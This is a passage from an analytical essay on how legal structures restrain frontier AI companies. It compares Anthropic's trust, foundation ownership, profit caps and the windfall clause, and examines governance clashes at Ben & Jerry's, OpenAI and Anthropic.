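The critics' complaint about secrecy has lost most of its force since October 2026, when Anthropic filed the trust agreement. Their worry about investors is also weaker, because the founders now hold the deciding vote on general matters. It is still doubtful whether the trust would act against the company's leaders. Its best-known acts are appointments, and the directors it has chosen are experienced executives and officials whom many ordinary companies would gladly appoint. An appointment that the founders also welcome is little evidence of whether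 the trust would insist on a director they opposed.

The empty seats are stronger evidence. The trust left a board seat vacant for at least four months and so lost its majority among the serving directors, because a tie would go to the chief executive. A body that took its power to stop a release seriously would have treated that vacancy as urgent. There may be an innocent explanation, since good candidates are scarce and many have conflicts of interest, but a disagreement over a dangerous model could have arisen in any of those months.

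More openness about the trust's work would help settle the argument. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish one of these reports every year, twice as often as the PBC statute requires. The most useful evidence would be a list of the risk reports the trustees approved or refused, with their reasons.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit

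Anthropic discloses the directors' balancing duty on the cover of its preliminary prospectus. Elsewhere in the filing, the company warns that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to the model or withhold it from general use. Investors therefore know that Anthropic may give up revenue for safety.

Lichtenberg quotes the filing's blunter warning about control, that holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote." People who bought shares after reading this would struggle to persuade a judge that a three-month delay had surprised them. But they can still sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who hold stock. The founders would need those employees' votes to overrule the trust.

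## Other ways to own a company: nonprofits, foundations, purpose trusts and profit caps

Anthropic's trust affects who sits on the board, but investors still receive the company's profits. Other forms of ownership send some or all of the profits elsewhere, so the people in control have less to gain from an early release. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get this kind of ownership.

### DeepMind's "global interest company"

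Google bought DeepMind, then a small London research company, in 2014. The founders later began negotiating for independence, and *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, describes the founders' plan. DeepMind would have become a "global interest company" limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has no shareholders and that charities often use. Independent trustees would have sat alongside the directors who ran the business, and would have made some of their reasoning public. The company would have spent much of its profit on technologies with a public benefit, such as carbon capture and nuclear fusion.

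With a public purpose in the company's constitution, DeepMind's directors could have voted for a three-month delay without having to show that it would help Google.

Google would have given up its ownership of DeepMind, its control of the board and the profits from much of DeepMind's work outside Google's business. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, would also have had to accept limits on using the technology for weapons and surveillance. Alphabet would have kept an exclusive license to the technology, but it would also have continued to fund DeepMind.

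DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. According to the *Journal*, Google thought a nonprofit-style structure made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the plan was too much for Google at the time.

The founders had also looked for money elsewhere. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, reports that Suleyman and his co-founder Demis Hassabis persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward a spinout. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let DeepMind go. But DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, so Hoffman's pledge would have covered less than two years of losses at that rate. Google owned the company outright and could refuse. The founders would have had more leverage before the sale, when they could have made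 the new form a condition of it, though Google might have paid less or decided not to buy.

Suleyman told Wiblin that he had spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to add outside oversight, and that "naturally, power doesn't want that." Without a new legal form, DeepMind's independence depended on Google's goodwill. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit, reporting to Google's chief executive (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Several engineers told Fortune they feared the barrier between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026)). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

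In the same reshuffle, the senior Google scientist Jeff Dean left to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. Google gives up far less under this arrangement than it would have under the DeepMind plan, because a public benefit corporation still pays its profits to stockholders.

### Industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a commercial company. It has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and its directors must follow the purpose its founder wrote. The form is most common in northern Europe. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) cites an estimate that Denmark has about 1,400 of these foundations, which account for 5% to 10% of the country's economic activity.

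Foundations can control a company through shares with extra votes or by owning all of it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes, and outside investors own most of the rest. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg through similar high-vote shares and spends its dividends on research. In Germany, the Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the optics company Zeiss, and its statutes forbid it to sell.

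A foundation that controls a company can block the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe, in which a bidder buys a "clean" company to make it "dirty." Investors who dislike a three-month delay can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the foundation or sell the company over its objections.

Like OpenAI's nonprofit, the foundation may still want the early release. If it owned the whole company in the worked example, it would expect to gain the same $1.1 billion as any other owner. Giving profits to charity changes the decision only if the foundation also counts the harm to outsiders, or if it cares more than other owners about not losing the company. The second motive is plausible, because many founders instruct their foundations to keep the business alive. A company that took a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin four times a year would have nearly a 10% chance of destroying itself within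 25 years. A foundation that can never sell would bear all of that risk, whereas an investor may expect to sell long before the 25 years are up.

An owner with a charitable purpose can also be as impatient about competition as an investment fund. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs, the foundation that controls the company demanded faster change. The company's chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair became chair of the company's board. The dispute was not about dangerous products.

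### Evidence on foundation-owned companies

Hwang and Lund try to explain why companies without powerful shareholders do well. The usual theory, from the law professor Henry Hansmann, is that customers trust nonprofits in fields such as nursing care, where quality is hard to judge. That theory can't explain the success of breweries or furniture stores. Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose can replace shareholders' supervision because it gives managers a goal, motivates staff, and provides a standard to which employees and customers can hold the company. They also expect such companies to be more stable. Anthropic is one of their examples, although its trustees must also weigh stockholders' profits.

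The theory predicts commitment to a purpose, but not necessarily caution. Staff who believe their purpose is to cure diseases with AI could work harder for less pay but also resent delays.

The best evidence on foundation ownership comes from Denmark. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. Advocates often cite Thomsen's research to claim that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Much of that gap may come from selection, because founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business.

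Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that foundation-owned companies carry out roughly half of Denmark's research and development. This is far above their share of the economy, but several of the largest are drug companies, which spend heavily on research regardless of who owns them.

Foundation-owned companies seem to be about as profitable as other companies. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen compared about 110 of them in Denmark between 2003 and 2008 and found that they did better financially when the foundation's board kept its distance from the business and judged it much as an outside investor would. The board of a foundation set up to restrain a company would also want that distance, but would have to judge the company by something other than profit.

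One American case suggests that outside investors can lose money when a charity controls a company. In 2002 the trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey, for the benefit of a school for poor children, planned to sell its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale because it might hurt the town of Hershey, and the trust dropped the plan. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that the plan had raised the share price by more than 25% and that its collapse lowered the price by nearly 12%. They put shareholders' loss at about $2.7 billion. They saw this as a waste, but the case also shows that a public official can make a charitable owner put local people ahead of the share price.

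None of this research measures the risk of catastrophe. Following 110 companies for six years yields about 660 company-years. If each company ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster every year, a study of that size would have an even chance of recording no disasters. It therefore could not show whether foundations had halved the risk or doubled it. Survival is also the wrong measure, because a company can survive a disaster that harms other people.

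Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether foundation ownership makes companies more careful about how their products are used. In 2011 the Danish drug company Lundbeck, which a foundation controls, restricted sales of a sedative to stop American prisons from using it in executions. But the drug was a small part of its business, and Pfizer, an ordinary stockholder-owned company, imposed similar limits on its own drugs in 2016. The German engineering group Bosch, in which a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital, supplied engine software that Volkswagen and other carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests. Bosch accepted a €90 million fine in 2019 for inadequate supervision.

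### Purpose trusts and community interest companies

Patagonia separates control from profit more completely than most foundations do. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the company, then worth about $3 billion. A purpose trust received all the voting shares, which make up 2% of the total. Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit, received the other 98%, which carry no votes. It collects the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest, expected to be about $100 million a year.

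If the company in the worked example had this structure, the trust would decide on the delay and the nonprofit would bear nearly all the cost. The nonprofit might complain that the money could have protected forests, but it could not replace the directors. Anthropic also has a purpose trust, but investors, founders and staff hold the shares that earn its profits. The Chouinards could give away their profit-earning shares because they owned the whole company and needed no outside money.

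American founders who want a foundation to own their company face a further obstacle in tax law. Since 1969, a private foundation has generally had to keep its stake in any one business below about 20%. In 2018 Congress made an exception, with the food company Newman's Own in mind, for foundations that own all of a business and give away all its profits. A foundation could not use this exception to own an AI company that sold shares to investors.

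The UK's community interest company, which dates from 2005, limits profit without requiring founders to give up their shares. It may pay out no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends to ordinary investors. An "asset lock" stops it from passing its other assets to them, and if the company closes, any remaining assets must go to a charity or a similar body. It must also pursue activities that a reasonable person would see as benefiting the community.

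Unlike a Delaware public benefit corporation, a UK community interest company answers to a specialist public regulator, which can remove directors, appoint a manager or sue in the company's name. If Parliament gave the regulator technical staff and told it to watch for dangerous products, it could enforce a duty that stockholders would not. At present the regulator mostly oversees small social enterprises and rarely intervenes.

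The dividend limit alone would not change the decision to release the model on Monday. If investors took 35% of every gain and every loss, their expected benefit from releasing early would fall from $1.1 billion to $385 million, but they would still want the early release.

### OpenAI's profit cap

Unlike a percentage, a fixed cap stops investors from gaining anything more once they reach it. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited first-round investors to 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Press reports put the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion at 20 times.

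OpenAI said the cap was meant to share the wealth from AI and to stop investors and employees from caring only about profit. Weiss doubts that it achieved the second aim. A very high cap has no effect, since nobody expects to reach it. If $10 million had bought 1% of OpenAI, a cap of 100 times would have mattered only once the company had paid out $100 billion. A lower cap can make investors too cautious about money to pay for safety.

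His example is a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, one of whom has a capped return. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the startup's value to $120 million, by avoiding lawsuits, or of lowering it to $90 million. The feature adds $5 million on average, so the uncapped owner expects to gain $2.5 million. If the other owner's cap is $50 million, he gains nothing when the startup's value rises but loses $5 million when it falls, so he votes against the feature unless he cares enough about the public.

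In that example, the safety measure is the gamble. The same cap gives the owner a reason to wait when the gamble is a release that could cause a catastrophe. The table compares Weiss's capped owner with an investor who holds 1% of the $900 billion company.

| Cap on the investor's payout | Expected change from Weiss's safety feature | Expected change from releasing the risky model on Monday |
| --- | --- | --- |
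| A tenth of the stake's value | None | –$0.9 million |
| Equal to the stake's value | –$2.5 million | –$9 million |
| Ten times the stake's value | +$2.5 million | +$11 million |

An investor whose stake has already reached the cap would get none of the $2 billion from an early release but would still lose everything in a disaster. A cap that investors expect to reach could therefore lead them to side with the safety staff. The extra money would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled OpenAI, so the cap moved the financial temptation to the people who could stop a release. Their legal duty to the mission was supposed to keep them from giving in to it.

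Caps also matter less to investors who profit in other ways. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, according to figures Weiss cites. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer can earn its return by selling it computing power, which a cap on its shares would not limit. Sam Altman reportedly had stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI or discussed doing so, including the fusion startup Helion.

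OpenAI weakened the cap before dropping it. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, making it about six times as high after a decade. In May 2025 Altman said the company would move to ordinary stock because the cap, which had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, no longer made sense. After the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI said all its equity holders owned "traditional stock that participates proportionally" in its success. Weiss treats this as only a possible rollback, since OpenAI never published the final terms of the caps, but stock that shares in every gain is hard to reconcile with a limit on returns.

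### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed a milder limit in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a binding promise, well before it became extremely profitable, to give away part of any profits above a very high level, set as a share of world economic output. In their illustrative schedule, a company gives away none of its annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything higher.

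If world output were $100 trillion, a company would start paying once its annual profit reached $100 billion. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $209 billion, about a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that Delaware law permits such a clause. The state's company statute allows charitable gifts, and the business judgment rule protects directors who reasonably expect a gift to help the company. A windfall is unlikely when directors sign the clause, so the promise costs stockholders little on average, while the company gets immediate benefits such as goodwill from governments and an advantage in recruiting. The argument is strong for a young company. It would be weaker for a board that already expected enormous profits when it signed, because the expected gift would be much larger and the goodwill might not justify it.

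The clause would have almost no effect on the three-month delay, since the $2 billion at stake is far below the level at which payments begin. It might reduce the pressure to race, because a company that expects the public to receive a share of its rival's profits has less reason to fear losing. But the clause deals with how to distribute the money from AI, so a company could release something dangerous and still keep its promise in full.

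### Can these forms raise enough money?

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide a startup's votes and profits to favor the public interest. He judges them by whether they change decisions and whether they cost society more than they save. Ordinary startups give investors both votes and unlimited profits because investors can't easily tell good projects from bad ones. Votes let investors oversee the founders, and unlimited profits let a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A founder who withholds either must expect to raise less money or sell shares at a lower price.

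The terms of OpenAI's funding support his argument. According to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes, a $6.6 billion round in late 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to provide up to $40 billion with its partners, but kept the right to cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

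OpenAI had still obtained commitments of more than $13 billion from Microsoft while the profit cap and the nonprofit's control were in place. Weiss attributes this to OpenAI's exceptional founders and expects an average startup to do much worse. That is a good reason not to require such forms of every AI startup, but it is a weaker objection to requiring them at the frontier, because the few companies that could cause a catastrophe are also the ones investors most want to fund.

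Investors have been more willing to give up votes than profits. In its record listing, Anthropic sold shares that carry little say over the company but have no limit on returns. Until 2007, Carlsberg's foundation had to own more than half of the company's capital, which restricted how many shares the brewer could sell. The foundation then changed its charter to require only a majority of the votes and at least a quarter of the capital. The next year, Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for an acquisition. A foundation or trust can therefore control a company that raises very large sums, as long as it lets outsiders keep most of the gains.

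A controller who keeps the votes still depends on whoever supplies the money. Weiss imagines a startup whose controller cares only about the public. Its product would be worth 5 units to society without an added safety feature and 15 with it, but an investor threatens to withdraw and close the company unless it releases the product at once. The controller gives in, because 5 is better than nothing. If the product would instead do 5 units of net harm without the feature, she lets the company close.

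In the worked example, early release costs society $5 billion on average, so by the same reasoning a guardian facing that threat should refuse unless she thinks the company's survival is worth more than that to the public. Leaders of AI companies often believe something like this, and a determined investor could exploit that belief.

Weiss also warns that independent controllers may misjudge the technology. Founders usually understand it better than any outsider, and a controller who distrusts their motives may block a safe product. This matters most for risks that are hard to assess technically, including many catastrophic ones.

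## What happened when mission and money collided

Few legal devices for putting a mission above profit have faced a serious test. Independent directors at OpenAI and the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's used their powers against investors' wishes and lost. In 2026, Anthropic's managers gave up business in one decision and speed in another, and so far both have held.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

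When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the company's social mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe in detail how this worked and how it broke down. (Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

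Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, so Unilever could not dismiss them even though it owned all the shares. The board could block any licensing or other use of the Ben & Jerry's name that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who was in charge of all the staff.

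For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 they objected when the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever gave way.

Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever broke publicly over Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had made and sold the ice cream there under license since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in that territory were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's license at the end of 2022. The board had decided this over Unilever's objections. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement," and the directors publicly disowned that promise.

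Unilever suffered most of the damage. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. Fried and Reiter put the immediate fall in its market value at almost $10 billion, while Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The boycott can't explain the whole fall, because Unilever also published disappointing results that July. Its chief executive announced his retirement the next year, but by then Unilever had also failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK, and an activist investor had joined its board.

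In June 2022, six months before the license was due to end, Unilever bypassed the board. To settle a lawsuit brought by Zinger, it transferred to him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the disputed territory, along with the rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic, allowing him to sell the ice cream indefinitely.

The board sued Unilever after the transfer closed. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, but Zinger kept the business. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years in office. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors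 asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

An AI company's safety board with the same powers might be able to block a model's release, but the owner could sell the model to someone who would release it. OpenAI's nonprofit can veto some major asset sales, but Anthropic's trust would get only advance notice.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had much more power than the Ben & Jerry's board. They controlled the nonprofit that ran the business, chose their own successors and had no legal obligation to put investors first. The board had six members at the start of the crisis: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

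On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman in a video call, without Brockman present. It announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit business and had committed up to $13 billion to it, had only a few minutes' notice.

Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to take Altman back, and they did not need a court to do so. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. That was a reasonable legal argument, because a charity's purpose can matter more than the survival of a business it owns.

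On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join it to lead a new research team. By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen as interim chief executive.

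The directors still had all the legal powers they had held on Friday, but they were about to lose nearly all their staff. On November 22 they agreed to reinstate Altman, and all of them except D'Angelo agreed to leave the board. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, as Stokel-Walker notes. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, and OpenAI announced the findings in March 2024, after most of the directors who dismissed Altman had left. In the popular account, the board dismissed him because he was neglecting safety. Press reports described directors who feared he was selling products too quickly, and a quarrel between Altman and Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

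The two explanations overlap to some extent. The board reportedly did not know that OpenAI had released ChatGPT until after the launch, and directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't supervise safety either. But if the review is right, the board lost a fight over who should run the company, not over whether to stop a dangerous model. It had given staff and investors very little explanation for its decision. If it could have pointed to a specific danger, it might have kept more employees on its side.

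The threat to leave would have been just as serious in a dispute over a dangerous model. If the engineers had moved to Microsoft and rebuilt their work there, the directors could not have contained the technology by shutting down OpenAI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

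The department had leverage beyond the contract. It threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, which could have driven away defense contractors too. Anthropic refused to drop its limits and lost government business. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, led the refusal. He did not need any special legal power to do so, because any company can turn down a customer's terms. Even an ordinary board could have defended the refusal as good for business.

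The dispute concerned how one customer could use a technology, so it tested only part of containment. Anthropic kept developing its models and selling them to everyone else. A board that shut down a dangerous product would have to persuade investors to accept the permanent loss of the company's main business, which Anthropic did not have to do.

### A six-week delay, eleven days after the listing

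Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

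Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human intentions and values. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers may slow the company more than the delay itself if they last beyond January.

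Anthropic's managers could have ordered the delay even if Anthropic had been an ordinary company. Nobody with power over the company is known to have resisted the delay. New stockholders could not have outvoted the founders, and the prospectus had warned them of such delays.

The delay will probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the model behind this estimate probably understates the effect slightly. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so it can keep improving its methods while it waits.

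Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. That could matter more if the company kept doing it. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a 37-day delay to superintelligence, using the same group's model. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

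Both measures fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. But the AI Futures estimate covers when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how safe the next model will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the weights from theft, the delay could prevent a great deal of harm without postponing dangerous AI by much.

Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, and they finished the day up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing. The Korean report 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, gives safety as one possible reason for the rise, but also mentions bargain hunters who bought after the shares fell below their $83 offer price the previous week. Other technology shares also rose that day, with Alphabet up 7.4%.

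One day's trading suggests that a listed AI company can announce a short delay without its share price collapsing. It can't show that the market rewards restraint, because Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and that news may have impressed investors more than the delay worried them.

Some safety advocates thought Anthropic had done too little. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on AI systems that improve their successors. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his essay announcing the delay.

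### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

Fried and Reiter accept the usual criticism that mission guardians may give in to investors, but they argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians whom nobody can remove answer only to themselves, so they can persist with an idea that harms other people.

Fried and Reiter see this "double trouble" at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, where guardians harmed or endangered investors and defeated their own purpose. The Ben & Jerry's board wanted to end certain sales but instead left the seller with permanent rights. OpenAI's board removed a chief executive it distrusted, but within a week he was back and most of the directors were leaving. Sutskever and Murati, described in press reports as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left and started competing companies.

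The proposed remedy is a "kill switch" that would let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, like the failsafe in Anthropic's 2023 trust. Fried and Reiter expect guardians to compromise before investors use it. They also think investors would probably not dismiss the guardians if humanity were really in danger, because few investors would oppose protecting it, and those few would fear public criticism or government intervention.

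The evidence for the argument is thin, since by Fried and Reiter's count only three companies have ever had such guardians. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch because these companies have no outside investors in the relevant sense. They also exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where the controlling trust or foundation depends on the company's profits. These exclusions are a reasonable way to isolate the conflict they want to study, but two failures among three companies are little evidence of how often such arrangements fail.

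Counting only public crises also misses successes, which are harder to see than failures. Ben & Jerry's had independent directors for more than twenty years before the public break, and those directors may have prevented decisions besides the plant closure. OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models without any public conflict.

It is also unclear whether unremovable guardians caused the damage. OpenAI's directors formally could not be removed, but employees and investors forced most of them out within five days. An override might have made their departure quicker and calmer, but it would not have put safety-minded directors in charge. Magnum eventually forced out the Ben & Jerry's directors too. Fried and Reiter reply that everyone had treated those directors as unaccountable for more than four years, and that the directors did considerable harm to Unilever in that time. This argument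 supports protecting investors more than it supports protecting the mission.

Whether the guardians defeated their own mission depends on what they were trying to do. If OpenAI's board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, the later departure of safety researchers was a side effect of a management dispute. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders had years earlier. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

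A more basic problem with the override is that, in the worked example, a guardian who blocks an early release will almost always look unreasonable afterward. The release would cause no disaster in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a small investor expects to gain far more from it than she would lose as a member of the public. Fried and Reiter expect investors to use the override when they think guardians are being unreasonable.

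Investors would probably let a three-month delay stand, because ending it would gain them only about 0.12% of the company's value and they would have to organize a large majority to do it. A permanent shutdown could cost them the whole $900 billion, which would give them a strong incentive to remove the guardians even if the guardians were right.

Fried and Reiter admit that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little, and that they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians fully protected. They add that one company's guardians will achieve little if its rivals take up whatever it abandons. Their advice is sound for protecting investors from guardians who waste their money, but much less helpful if the public needs protection from the investors.

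Anthropic has since moved away from this design. Its founders and employees, rather than outside investors, now appear to have the power to overrule its trust, which gives new investors less protection than Fried and Reiter recommend.

### Conviction or legal form?

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt offers a different explanation for why some companies resist pressure. In the paper's comparison, OpenAI had more elaborate legal protections but did not visibly resist the Defense Department, while Anthropic had fewer protections and did. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form."

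The paper also argues that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form has the opposite of its intended effect at OpenAI. Delaware designed the form to protect directors of for-profit companies who give up some profit for the public good. OpenAI started with a mission and used the form to make room for profit, so the same protection now covers directors who move away from the mission. This argument describes OpenAI's commercial decisions well, but it doesn't fully account for the mission-only clause, which forbids directors to weigh profit on safety questions.

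The Pentagon dispute did not really test that clause, because OpenAI's directors might not have thought it covered the terms of a military contract. OpenAI also signed its own agreement with the department and said the agreement included similar limits. If its leaders believed this, they may have seen no conflict with their mission. Goldblatt's comparison involves only two companies, which differed in their leaders, customers and investors as well as their legal forms.

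A wider comparison suggests that the chief executive's position matters a great deal.

| Decision | Chief executive's position | Opposition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben & Jerry's board opposes a plant closure, 2008 | Wanted to close it | Unilever owned the company | Plant stayed open, by the board's account |
| Ben & Jerry's board ends an Israeli license, 2021 | Sided with Unilever | Unilever controlled the staff and assets | Licensee gained permanent rights |
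| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Altman wanted to return | Staff threatened to leave; Microsoft offered them jobs | Board reversed itself |
| OpenAI's committee asks for two model delays | No resistance, according to its chair | None known | Models delayed |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Led the refusal | Government threatened its business | Limits kept, government business lost |
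| Anthropic delays its next training run, 2026 | Announced the delay | None known | Delay due to last until at least January |

In the disputes that became public, restraint held when the chief executive supported it. Guardians who acted against management lost, except perhaps over the plant, where much less was at stake. The six decisions are too few and too different to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because managers control the staff and information that a board needs to carry out its decisions.

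Conviction alone does not explain the results. The directors at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI also had strong convictions, and some of OpenAI's were prepared to risk the whole company, but they lacked the support of the people who did the work. Amodei could act on his convictions because he already ran Anthropic and most of its staff appeared willing to keep working for him.

The company's legal form also helped Amodei, since no outside investor could simply replace him. In February 2026 a large enough majority of stockholders could have overridden the trust, but did not. At a startup whose investors controlled the board, a chief executive with the same convictions might have lost his job or accepted the Pentagon's terms to keep it. Since the listing, the founders' special voting share has given Amodei further protection.

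Outsiders also find it difficult to rely on conviction. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less favorable, arguing that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. In the same month that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it loosened the safety policy that could have required it to stop a release.

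Goldblatt still sees some value in legal structure, because it can expose a failure and bring consequences even when it can't prevent one. A public dismissal or a resignation by a trustee can alert regulators to a dispute they would otherwise miss. This helps most when the leader is wrong or a less cautious person takes over. Amodei promises in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but no legal device requires his successor to hold the same belief or to act on it.

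## Should statute impose a safety duty, or regulate the technology directly?

A company that writes a safety duty into its own charter binds nobody else. A careless rival may decline to do the same and release the technology that the first company is holding back. A legislature could impose the duty on every developer, or it could leave directors' duties alone and control what companies may build and sell.

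Delaware's judges are unlikely to create a safety duty themselves. In July 2026, the Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (Gadinis, 2026).

The federal government has so far relied on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty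 under it.

### Five proposals

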